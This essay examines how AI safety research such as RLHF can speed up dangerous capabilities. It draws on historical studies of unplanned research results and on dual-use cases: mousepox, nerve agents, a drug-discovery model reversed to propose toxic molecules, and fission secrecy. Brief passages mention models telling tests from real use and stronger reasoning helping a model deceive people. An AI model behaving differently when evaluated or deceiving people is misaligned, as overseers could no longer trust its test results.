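# When AI safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities, and the case for planning its path

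## What are side benefits of research, and why can they be a danger in AI safety?

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers so that it would do what its users asked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training also made the model far more useful. Raters preferred the answers of a small version trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

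AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Like other research, it has side benefits, which are useful results that researchers were not aiming for. Side benefits are a reason to fund research freely in most fields, but they may be a danger in AI safety, because a discovery that makes AI systems more useful can also hasten the development of systems capable of contributing to a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is and whether planning could reduce it.

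RLHF doesn't quite fit as an example of a side benefit, since Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that follows instructions. The side benefit came later, when RLHF played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT, as Nielsen (2025) recalls in *ASI existential risk*. ChatGPT's success then helped start a heavily funded race towards more powerful systems.

### Useful to whom?

Calling something a "benefit" here does not mean that it is good, only that it is useful to someone. Sandberg gives an example in *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors saw no significant military or economic value in the work, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project, so his research helped the Soviet Union's Cold War opponent.

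The online forum post *safety isn’t safety without a social model* applies the same thought to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to the post, no technical field, including alignment, is guaranteed to help humanity regardless of who uses its ideas, though researchers would like to find one.

General capabilities are an AI system's broad competence across tasks such as reasoning, planning and coding. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control. The two overlap a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same ability can help a company patch its code or a criminal break into it.

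A safety project can achieve its goal and still add to the danger. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes two ways a researcher might improve on an existing model's score on some measure of safety. The new model might score better and be otherwise no more capable, or it might score better because it is more capable in general. The paper calls an increase in general capabilities that comes from safety work, as in the second case, a "capabilities externality", borrowing the economists' word for an effect on people outside a transaction.

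One of their examples is research to make models more truthful, which can also make them more capable. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more honest, better calibrated (confident only when it is likely to be right) or more accurate, and greater accuracy is greater capability. Training on users' preferences, another of their examples, has a similar problem because users prefer smarter models.

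Improving a model's capabilities can also make it safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, makes models both more accurate and harder to fool. A model that understands the world better may also be less likely to cause unintended damage. But greater capabilities don't reliably improve safety. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a language model whose stronger reasoning helps it avoid harmful answers but could also help it deceive people.

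Some of the confusion comes from the word "capability", which can mean what a system can do or what people can get done with it. Better alignment almost by definition improves the second. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injures children, so an engineer who fixes the fault makes the product viable without making the robot more intelligent. Safety work can therefore speed up AI development by making systems worth deploying, even if their scores on every reasoning test stay the same.

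The importance of a capability externality depends on its counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrives because of the research. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in March that a product team elsewhere would have found in June. The method arrives three months early. A dangerous system that relies on it might also arrive three months early, or no earlier if its builders were waiting for computer chips anyway.

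### How developers make AI models, and what safety researchers do

Developers build today's leading models with deep learning. They feed large amounts of data through a network of connected units, and when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Developers don't program the resulting skills by hand, which is one reason new capabilities sometimes surprise them.

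Pretraining a language model mostly consists of training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model knows a lot but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, and RLHF is one form of it. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three steps in RLHF. First, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Then a separate "reward model" learns from people's ratings to predict which outputs they will like. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

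Evaluation means testing what the model does well and what dangerous things it could do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between models' test results before release and their behaviour in the world, and notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

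According to the same assessment, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine-tuning method that makes users prefer a small model to one a hundred times its size is therefore worth a lot of money, whatever its inventors intended. The assessment also reports that since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. RLHF and related safety methods are also applied after pretraining, so they are close to the techniques that produce much of the new capability.

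Safety research is wider than RLHF. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into four areas:

- Robustness research helps systems to withstand attacks and unusual situations.
- Monitoring research helps people to detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour.
- Alignment research tries to make the systems themselves less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power.
- Systemic safety research deals with the surroundings, such as poor decision-making by institutions or malicious uses of AI.

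Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, is most directly useful for monitoring, but researchers in the other areas also use it.

"Understand what happens inside neural networks" is a research direction, meaning a broad area that people judge promising, without a stated sequence of steps to an end result. A roadmap would state the steps from present work to a goal, their by-products, and the conditions for stopping. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, another forum post, argues roughly that interpretability has remained a direction. On this view, the field absorbs more effort than its promise justifies, lacks a plan for moving on to the different work that much more powerful systems would require, and does too little to keep results that could advance capabilities from spreading.

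Researchers can choose their next project by back-chaining or forward-chaining. Back-chaining means reasoning backward from a desired outcome. For example, a researcher who wants operators to be able to shut down any AI system asks what she would need to know to make that possible, then what she would need to learn first, until she reaches a project for this year. Forward-chaining means choosing by what can be learned next, without a fixed end use, as when people study part of a network because a new tool has made it visible. A roadmap depends heavily on back-chaining, while much of the case for free research rests on the successes of forward-chaining.

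### Differential progress

The usual answer to capability externalities is differential progress, which means advancing protective knowledge faster than the knowledge that creates the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" and argued for it in *Existential risks*, a 2002 article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, though Sandberg traces it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

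The article is about existential risks, roughly those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom was pessimistic about bans because he thought that, in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be terminal if the ban covers a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. So Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and hastening the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Vaccines and antiviral drugs should stay ahead of biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanotechnology should be in place before many states can build the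 weapons. He thought developments that help attack and defence equally were neutral for security in most cases.

In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellect, among the technologies worth having early, which may surprise readers who know the principle from AI safety. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help with the other risks. The principle is about considering the order in which technologies are developed, but it doesn't settle which order is best. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning from 2002 will worry less about safety research that speeds AI up.

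Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue in *Differential technology development* that the principle is useful in practice only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg adds that foresight is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. Yet he also thinks the principle very clearly applies to AI, because developing powerful AI before a method for making it safe looks disastrous. Even when it is obvious that safety methods should come first, it can be very hard to tell whether a particular project will make AI safer or more dangerous.

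Sandberg's distinction between defensive and safety technologies helps explain why side benefits can be a danger in AI safety. Defensive technologies protect people from a risky technology without changing it, while safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is defensive, and improving it doesn't make quantum computers faster. Alignment research modifies the AI system, so any side effects of the modification also change the technology that people are worried about.

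Singling out the capabilities that safety researchers need most doesn't help much either. Some people propose speeding up skills such as conceptual reasoning so that AI systems can assist with alignment. The forum post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises the worry that weaknesses in these skills also hold back ordinary AI development, so progress on them would speed up everything and leave less time for safety plans that cannot be hurried.

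### The argument in premises

The case for planning the path of AI safety research comes down to four premises.

1. Research in a broad direction yields useful results that nobody planned.
2. In AI safety, some of these results make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.
3. The harm from their earlier arrival may be irreversible.
4. A roadmap can reduce the risk of that harm at an acceptable cost.

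If all four hold, safety researchers and their funders should ask for a roadmap, at least where a harmful side benefit is likely.

Premise 3, on irreversible harm, separates AI safety from most other fields. People usually discover an invention's bad effects and then regulate it, repair it or stop using it. Bostrom argued that trial and error is futile against existential risks because nobody gets a second trial. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point with a notional formula, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, which would leave the risk with no upper limit.

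Premise 2, on speeding up dangerous capabilities, would be true even if a side benefit brought a dangerous capability forward by only an afternoon. To support the conclusion, the acceleration has to be large enough to justify the drawback mentioned in premise 4, and most of the dispute is about how large the acceleration and the drawback are.

Few people reject premise 1, that broad research directions yield unplanned results, though the famous accidental discoveries in science may be memorable without being typical.

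The main objection to premise 2 is that safety research adds little to capabilities. Paul Christiano, who began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s, has argued that this incidental progress is a small part of total progress, and that others would have come to use RLHF anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes him but disagrees, arguing that the downsides are much higher than they may appear.

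An optimist can reply to premise 3 that institutions usually deal with the problems of a new technology as they appear, and will do so again. Nielsen thinks this is the best sceptical response to catastrophe scenarios in general, although he does not expect it to hold beyond the short term. Bostrom's argument for getting superintelligence early also challenges premise 3, since it implies that an earlier arrival might do more good than harm.

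Premise 4, that a roadmap helps and has acceptable drawbacks, attracts the most objections. Some critics say that nobody can plan a breakthrough, so a roadmap for work that depends on breakthroughs can't be realistic. Another objection is that requiring a roadmap would block useful safety work along with the harmful kind. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to keep capability externalities small, but they object to demanding that each project show a direct link to a particular failure. This demand, they argue, assumes that accidents have a single root cause. In complex systems, many indirect factors contribute, such as an organisation's safety culture or the cost of adding a safety feature, and planners who reason backward from a failure will tend to leave them out.

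Nielsen's own position challenges premise 4 from the opposite direction. He thinks alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities even when it succeeds, because it makes powerful AI commercially attractive and does little to stop other people from building unrestrained versions. If he is right, a roadmap that covers only technical safety research is too narrow, however well designed it is.

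## How often does research produce results that nobody aimed for?

It is hard to say how often research yields useful results that nobody planned, partly because people use "unplanned" to mean several different things. In the 1960s, two large studies of where new technology comes from reached opposite conclusions about the value of research done with no application in mind.

### How unplanned results come about

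Many unplanned results start with an anomaly, an observation that doesn't fit what the researcher expected. She has to notice it, decide that it is more than a mistake, and have the time and money to follow it up. *Serendipity* (Yaqub 2016, published in *Research Policy* in 2018) gives the example of the bacteria that cause stomach ulcers. The pathologist Robin Warren kept seeing bacteria in samples from patients with inflamed stomachs, although specialists believed that no bacteria lived there. Barry Marshall, a junior doctor, tried for months to grow them. He assumed they would take two days, so the laboratory threw away any dish that still looked empty after 48 hours. When Marshall went away for Easter, somebody left the dishes in the incubator for five days, and he returned to find the bacteria growing.

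Yaqub describes four mechanisms behind such discoveries. Researchers with a theory know what to expect, so they can recognize a surprise. Observers also need the right habits or instruments. Warren had learned as a pathologist to examine a sample systematically, whatever the theory of the stomach predicted. Errors can produce the surprise, as the forgotten dishes did, and networks of colleagues can explain a result or put it to use. Yaqub thinks each mechanism is necessary to some degree, but none is likely to be enough alone.

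General-purpose tools are another source of unplanned results. An instrument that a physicist builds to answer one question often helps answer many others, and medicine has taken X-rays, lasers and MRI scanners from physics in this way. Researchers also tend to try a new technique on everything they can, and they may have no theory about what they will find. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe without knowing that physicists had predicted it two decades earlier, and they understood their measurements only after contacting physicists who knew of the prediction.

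Other people can also reuse a result for purposes its discoverer never considered. In the 1850s William Perkin was trying to make a synthetic version of quinine, the malaria drug, when he accidentally made a dye from coal tar. Decades later Paul Ehrlich found that dyes could stain bacteria selectively, which made him wonder whether chemicals could also kill them selectively. Gerhard Domagk and others then tested synthetic dyes against disease and found some that worked, although the part of the molecule that killed the bacteria had nothing to do with its colour. Yaqub counts eight lucky discoveries between a folk remedy for fever and mass-produced penicillin. Nobody could have predicted that sequence, and it didn't depend on anyone looking for penicillin.

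### Four kinds of serendipity

The word "serendipity" dates from 1754, when Horace Walpole used it for the luck of three princes in a tale who kept discovering things they were not looking for. Yaqub classifies each discovery by whether the researcher had a particular problem in mind and which problem the discovery solved. This gives four types, which he names after Walpole, the sociologist Robert Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

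| Type | What the discoverer was doing | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a defined problem | A different problem | Pfizer was developing Viagra for angina when trials showed that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| Mertonian | Working on a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove |
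| Bushian | Exploring with no particular problem in mind, or not doing research at all | A problem people already had | Horace Wells saw a man on laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | Exploring with no particular problem in mind | A problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later thought of it when he heard about flying glass in car accidents |

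Not all of these types count as side benefits. Viagra is a clear case because Pfizer wasn't aiming for it, but Goodyear got exactly what he wanted and was surprised only by how he got it. A list of lucky discoveries that includes many stories like his will therefore exaggerate how often research produces side benefits. When researchers are exploring without a problem in mind, almost any practical use of their work is a side benefit.

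It can be hard to decide which type a discovery belongs to. Constantin Fahlberg found saccharin during a broad study of the properties of sugar, but a sugar import company had set up the programme, which makes it seem less like free exploration. Goodyear had a goal, though someone who looked only at the moment when his mixture touched the stove might think otherwise.

In 1945 Bush used unexpected discoveries to argue that the government should let scientists choose their own subjects. Yaqub thinks the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Walpolian and Mertonian discoveries both come from targeted research. Unexpected discoveries are no reason to prefer free research if targeted research produces just as many. But he allows that a few discoveries from free research may have mattered more than many others.

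Yaqub's examples can't show how common any of the types is. He collected 118 of them during six months in Merton's archive, and required only that each be plausible. Merton had suspected that many of the stories were exaggerated or were legends, and he left notes in the margins to check them, but he never resolved most of those notes. More importantly, the collection contains only discoveries, and to work out how often research produces a surprise, one would also need to know about the research that didn't produce any.

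### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department tried to do better by starting with finished products and tracing where their new parts came from. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The teams looked for science and technology that earlier equipment for a similar job had not used, and traced each new element back to "events". An event was a new idea together with the work in which somebody first examined or tested it. The teams documented 710 events.

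In 61% of these events, the work aimed to meet a specific system requirement, and more than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Basic research on an assigned problem was used in systems after about nine years, while some of the basic research done only to extend knowledge took 20 years or more. The teams traced only a handful of events to basic science that nobody had directed towards a use.

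The Defense Department had also paid for most of what it used. Between the mid-1940s and 1963 it spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If all of this research had been equally likely to be useful, the department would have funded about 60% of the knowledge in the weapons. The Hindsight report puts the share with direct or indirect Defense Department support at 95%. Most of the investigators worked for the department, so they may have found its contributions more easily. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that useful knowledge doesn't simply turn up in research done for other purposes.

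The method has several weaknesses:

- The teams looked only at contributions made after the Second World War, so they could not give credit to older science.
- They generally had about three months for each system, and found perhaps a third to a half of the events that a more exhaustive search might have turned up.
- They compared each system with its predecessor, which left out all the knowledge that both of them used.
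- A simple count of events gives the transistor the same weight as a modest improvement to a component.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged much of this in its report. It warned against drawing conclusions about the value of scientific knowledge as a whole, and added that people who only wanted a smaller amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

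People usually cite Hindsight as evidence for directed research, but some of its findings are a problem for planners. More than 80% of the events were used in more than one weapon system, and the people who produced the knowledge seldom knew about many of its eventual applications, especially at the more basic stages. So even military research with a clear purpose had many uses beyond the intended one.

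Planners were also bad at predicting what knowledge they would need. Development of the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 aircraft began only after somebody had given an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed, but it didn't. For Lance, about 41% of the events came after development had started. The Hindsight report explains that engineers judge a new system by extending their past experience, and that they have to guess more when the system is more advanced.

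The teams also looked at a sample of important scientific contributions that had not come from the recognised experts of the time. Typically, the researcher's colleagues knew about the approach and disagreed about its merit, and the successful researcher left the group and found money elsewhere. This is a good reason to have several funders in every field, whatever one thinks about directing research.

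### The reply from the National Science Foundation

In 1966 the journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that the Defense Department had rewritten Hindsight's passage on basic research after agencies including the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in the United States, expressed concern about a draft. The Foundation also commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), from researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology.

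The researchers traced five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). They classified the events behind each innovation as non-mission research, mission-oriented research or development. Non-mission research sought knowledge without special regard for its application, while mission-oriented research gathered information for a specific application. About 70% of the events were non-mission research, and these most often occurred 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

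Their account of ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895. It then moves through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years and contributions from laboratories around the world. Activity peaked in the 1930s. The first commercial use came in the early 1950s, when computers needed memory, a use that nobody studying crystals in 1895 could have been aiming for.

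### Why the two studies disagree

The usual explanation is the time window, since TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and Hindsight stopped at 1945. The TRACES figures allow a rough check. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented events. If an innovation has 100 events behind it, 70 of them non-mission, a study that looks back only 20 years will find 21 of those 70. It will also find about 20 of the other 30, depending on how many were development work, so the non-mission share falls from 70% to about half.

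So the window explains much of the disagreement, but about half is still far more than the handful that Hindsight found. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from what each study examined and how its researchers classified what they found. The Hindsight teams mostly examined improved versions of existing equipment, and they kept counting through development, when engineers do most of the work. The TRACES researchers chose new inventions, which are more likely than improved models to depend on recent science, and they stopped counting at the point of innovation.

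The two groups also defined a contributing event differently. Hindsight counted an idea only if somebody then examined or tested it through scientific or engineering work, which could miss a theoretical result that engineers merely relied on. TRACES used a separate team for each innovation, and each team had a good deal of discretion in classifying events. A team that read "for a specific application" strictly could put almost anything without a product in view under non-mission research. Each sponsor also got a result that suited it, though this doesn't prove either result wrong.

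A longer window isn't automatically better, either. Hindsight's teams found fewer events as they went further back, whereas one might expect the number to rise towards the edge of the window if it had cut off a large body of earlier research. Twenty years may be long enough for a mature technology that engineers improve step by step, but much too short for a new one.

Neither group counted side benefits directly. Someone who studies crystals out of curiosity may learn exactly what she hoped to, and a weapons engineer may find something he wasn't looking for. The studies do show that useful technology can draw on research done without that use in mind. The share of such research depends heavily on the technology and on how far back one looks.

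### Medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked a similar question about medicine in *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science* (1976). With the help of expert panels, they chose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung diseases and identified 529 key articles that supplied the knowledge doctors had needed for these advances. In 41% of these articles, the researchers had not been working on a clinical problem. Comroe and Dripps classified 62% as basic research.

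Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even when the subjects were sick patients. Since 62% of the articles were basic and only 41% lacked a clinical aim, at least a fifth must have been both basic and clinical in aim. The 41% is therefore the better guide to how much of the knowledge came from people with other purposes, and it is a substantial share. However, a different panel of experts might have considered different articles essential or defined "clinical" differently.

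The study became a standard argument for funding basic research, and the *British Medical Journal* returned to it a decade later in Smith's *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). But like Hindsight and TRACES, it starts with successes and works backward. All three studies can therefore show what fraction of useful knowledge came from research with another aim, or none, but not what fraction of such research turned out to be useful. Even if every important drug depended on research done out of curiosity, most such research might still produce nothing useful.

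Counting forward from grants avoids this. An analyst takes all the grants a funder made for one disease and counts how many of the resulting papers are about another. This includes the grants that produced nothing of note, so it can give a rate. It will still miss cases like Goodyear's, where the researcher reached the intended result in an unexpected way. It may also label a result as unplanned when the applicants expected it, for example because the two diseases share biology.

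### What a maze can show about searching without a goal

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used a computer program to evolve controllers for simulated robots in a maze. The program tested a set of controllers, kept those with the best scores, copied them with small random changes, and repeated this many times.

In one version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. In the other, called novelty search, the score depended on how far the robot's final position was from those of other robots, including earlier ones. Getting closer to the goal did not in itself raise the score.

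On the harder of two mazes, the search for the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the search for novelty in 39 of 40. Choosing controllers at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding progress towards the goal was no better than ignoring the scores. This is because the maze has dead ends close to the goal. A robot that drives into one scores well, while a robot that starts the long way round scores badly, and the program discards it. On the easier maze both methods always succeeded, though novelty search needed only about a third as many trials.

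This is good evidence that a measure of progress can mislead a search when the path to the goal first leads away from it. Research sometimes follows such a path. A funder in the 1890s who wanted better computing machines and scored projects by how much they helped with calculation would have rejected crystal chemistry.

But the experiment tells us much less about whether human researchers should have goals. The robots' program had only a single number to guide it and no understanding of the maze, whereas a scientist can recognise a dead end and reason about what lies behind it. The maze was also small and closed, so a program that keeps looking for new places will eventually reach the end. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so the robots could wander into empty space, novelty search lost most of its advantage. The space of possible research projects looks more like the open maze.

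Lehman and Stanley also defined novelty as ending up in a new position, which is close to what a maze requires. If they had rewarded robots for spinning in new ways, the result would probably have been different. A field that gives up on goals still needs someone to decide which kinds of novelty are worth having. A failed run in a simulated maze also uses only a little computer time and harms nobody, which isn't true of all research.

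### The economic case for funding spillovers

Economists have a separate reason to care about results that nobody aimed for, which is that research can benefit organisations that didn't pay for it. They call these benefits spillovers. Yaqub traces the classic argument about them to Richard Nelson's work of 1959 and Kenneth Arrow's of 1962. According to this argument, a firm that pays for research can't keep all the benefits, because competitors learn from the results. It therefore does less research than would be best for society, and the government can make up the difference.

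A firm won't take on a project that costs $10 million and would earn it $8 million. If the project would also bring other people $5 million, a benefit called a spillover, society would gain $3 million, and a subsidy of a little over $2 million would be enough to make the project happen. In general, society is better off whenever the firm's gain plus the spillover is greater than the cost, but the firm goes ahead only if its own gain is.

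A firm may be unable to use, or even understand, an unexpected result that a company in another industry can use. Yaqub points out that this makes the gap between what the firm earns and what society gains substantially larger than when competitors copy the result the firm was seeking. Relatedly, Nelson concluded that a firm with many products has more reason to pay for basic research, since it is more likely to have a use for whatever it finds. Viagra was an unexpected result that stayed largely inside one company.

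The argument depends on a rarely stated assumption that spillovers are good on average. If the spillover in the example were a loss of $5 million to other people, no subsidy would be justified. And if the firm stood to earn $12 million from the project, it would go ahead even though society would lose $3 million. Firms would then be doing too much research of this kind, and the same reasoning would support a tax or a restriction.

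The average spillover can be harmful even if most spillovers are beneficial. Suppose that of a hundred unplanned results, 99 are each worth $1 million to the public and one does $200 million of damage. The total is a loss of $101 million, even though a result picked at random would almost certainly be beneficial. Historical counts like Hindsight, TRACES and Comroe and Dripps's can't rule this out, because they all started from useful technologies, rather than disasters, and traced them back to the research behind them.

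## When has well-meant research produced a danger?

One way to see how research produces a danger is to work back from the danger and ask what the researchers wanted, what they got, whether anyone could have foreseen the danger, and whether a plan would have made a difference. The answers vary a lot between a virus meant to control mice, an insecticide, a drug-discovery program, nuclear fission and the space race.

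### The mousepox experiment

*Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) reports that Australia has a plague of mice about every four years, which costs the grain industry roughly $75 million in lost production. In 1988 the virologist Ron Jackson began working in Canberra on a virus that would make rabbits infertile. He first tested the idea on mice with mousepox, a virus that is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox. When the early results looked good, he realised the method might control mice too.

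By January 1998 Jackson and the immunologist Ian Ramshaw had a virus that sterilised 70% of the females in one strain of mice but failed in two others. They altered it again to overcome the resistance of one of these strains, and injected ten mice from that strain. Such mice normally survive even the most lethal known mousepox, but all ten were dead by the end of the month. By November the researchers had found that the altered virus also killed many vaccinated mice. This was alarming because mass vaccination would be the main defence if anyone used smallpox as a weapon.

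Jackson and Ramshaw's proposal went to a biosafety committee at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and then to a government committee on genetic manipulation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* reports that the researchers pointed out beforehand that the virus might kill the mice, but thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had been resistant. Jackson recalls that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment. Nobody seems to have asked what someone who wanted to alter smallpox could learn from a lethal result.

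Other scientists thought the team should have foreseen the result. Müllbacher and Lobigs (2001), in *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, accepted that changes in the virulence of modified viruses are generally hard to predict, but considered this one an exception. Jackson himself has said that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. Those papers made publication seem less risky, because some of the information was already public, but they also make the result look more predictable.

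A plan would probably not have prevented the first result, because the researchers had considered that outcome, judged it unlikely and gone ahead. But a plan might have changed what they did over the next ten months. They chose to test the virus on vaccinated mice. If they had been required to stop and consult outsiders when resistant animals died, the outsiders would have made that choice, though they might still have approved the test. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions experts who thought the researchers' paper helped the security field, because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

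Jackson and Ramshaw consulted others before publishing. Two leading smallpox experts saw no reason to suppress the results, and the Australian government did not object. Lewis and colleagues write that the government worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it could be. Critics replied that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger society. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper in February 2001, after the press had already reported on it. The Federation of American Scientists traces some of that coverage to a *New Scientist* interview on a different topic, in which Ramshaw happened to mention the forthcoming paper.

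Most of the oversight came later. According to a UK Parliament briefing, meetings of scientists and security experts after the attacks of September 2001 led to a statement by journal editors, a report by the US National Research Council and, in 2004, a national advisory board on biosecurity.

### Nerve agents

In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader produced tabun, a potent nerve poison, while trying to make a pesticide. The Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons* states that he had not intended to make a weapon. Two years later he discovered sarin, which army tests found to be ten times as toxic.

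Someone looking for chemicals that poison insects can expect to find a few that also poison people. It was much harder to foresee how poisonous those few would be, and Schrader himself called sarin's toxicity "astonishingly high".

The German state mostly determined what happened next. Lockwood, who wrote a history of insects in warfare, explains that a Nazi decree required people to report any invention with military potential. Schrader told the army about tabun and demonstrated it in Berlin, and the army gave him a new laboratory to continue the research. Tabun was an accident, but sarin is harder to call one, because by 1938 his sponsors were hoping for such results.

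The decree was itself a plan for side benefits, and it worked as the government intended. If, in 1935, Schrader had written down conditions for stopping, he could have followed them and looked for a different insecticide. But once he had made tabun, the law required him to report it. A researcher's own plan does little good if the people with power over the research want the dangerous result.

Germany stockpiled nerve agents during the Second World War but did not use them on European battlefields. One reason early in the war, the historian Florian Schmaltz said in an interview with Nachrichten aus der Chemie (2015), was that a fast-moving army would have had to advance through ground it had just contaminated. The discovery of nerve agents made a catastrophe possible, but whether one happened depended on military circumstances that no chemist could have predicted.

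### The drug-discovery model

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a test of software that the researchers' company used to look for new medicines. The software normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic. The researchers reversed this filter for a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

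The toxic molecules came from a deliberate test, unlike tabun, which was discovered by accident. However, the company had built the ability to find them as a by-product, without noticing. The researchers easily saw the danger once the conference invitation made them think about it, but it had not occurred to them in decades of using computers to find medicines.

This case is the most like AI safety research of the five, because the hazard came from a safety feature. A filter has to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, so a more accurate filter is also more useful to anyone who reverses it. Jonathan Tucker, introducing a collection of case studies on such technologies, calls this a dual-use dilemma, in which it is difficult to prevent misuse without giving up the benefits. Planning could not have removed the hazard from the software, but a company that had considered it at the start could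 have decided who would get access and which parts to keep private.

But the result is easy to exaggerate. The program's predictions may be wrong, and someone would still have to make a molecule on the list and turn it into a weapon they could deliver.

### Nuclear fission

In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons in Berlin, looking for heavier elements. They found much lighter ones instead, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split.

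Nobody had planned this discovery, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 that one nuclear reaction might set off others in a chain and release enormous energy. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Szilard had foreseen the danger, but he did not know which discovery would lead to it, and leading British physicists were right to think the chain reaction he had in mind was unworkable.

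Fission made a chain reaction much more plausible, provided that each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. In early 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep secret whether it did. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would work and taking precautions.

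Szilard's scheme gained surprisingly wide support after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia in March. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia group's papers. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, two prominent British physicists offered their support, and Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that such results could be kept from military experts.

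Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and Weart gives several reasons why they wanted to go on publishing:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- The group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.
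- If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought much closer than a bomb.
- Papers that circulated privately in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

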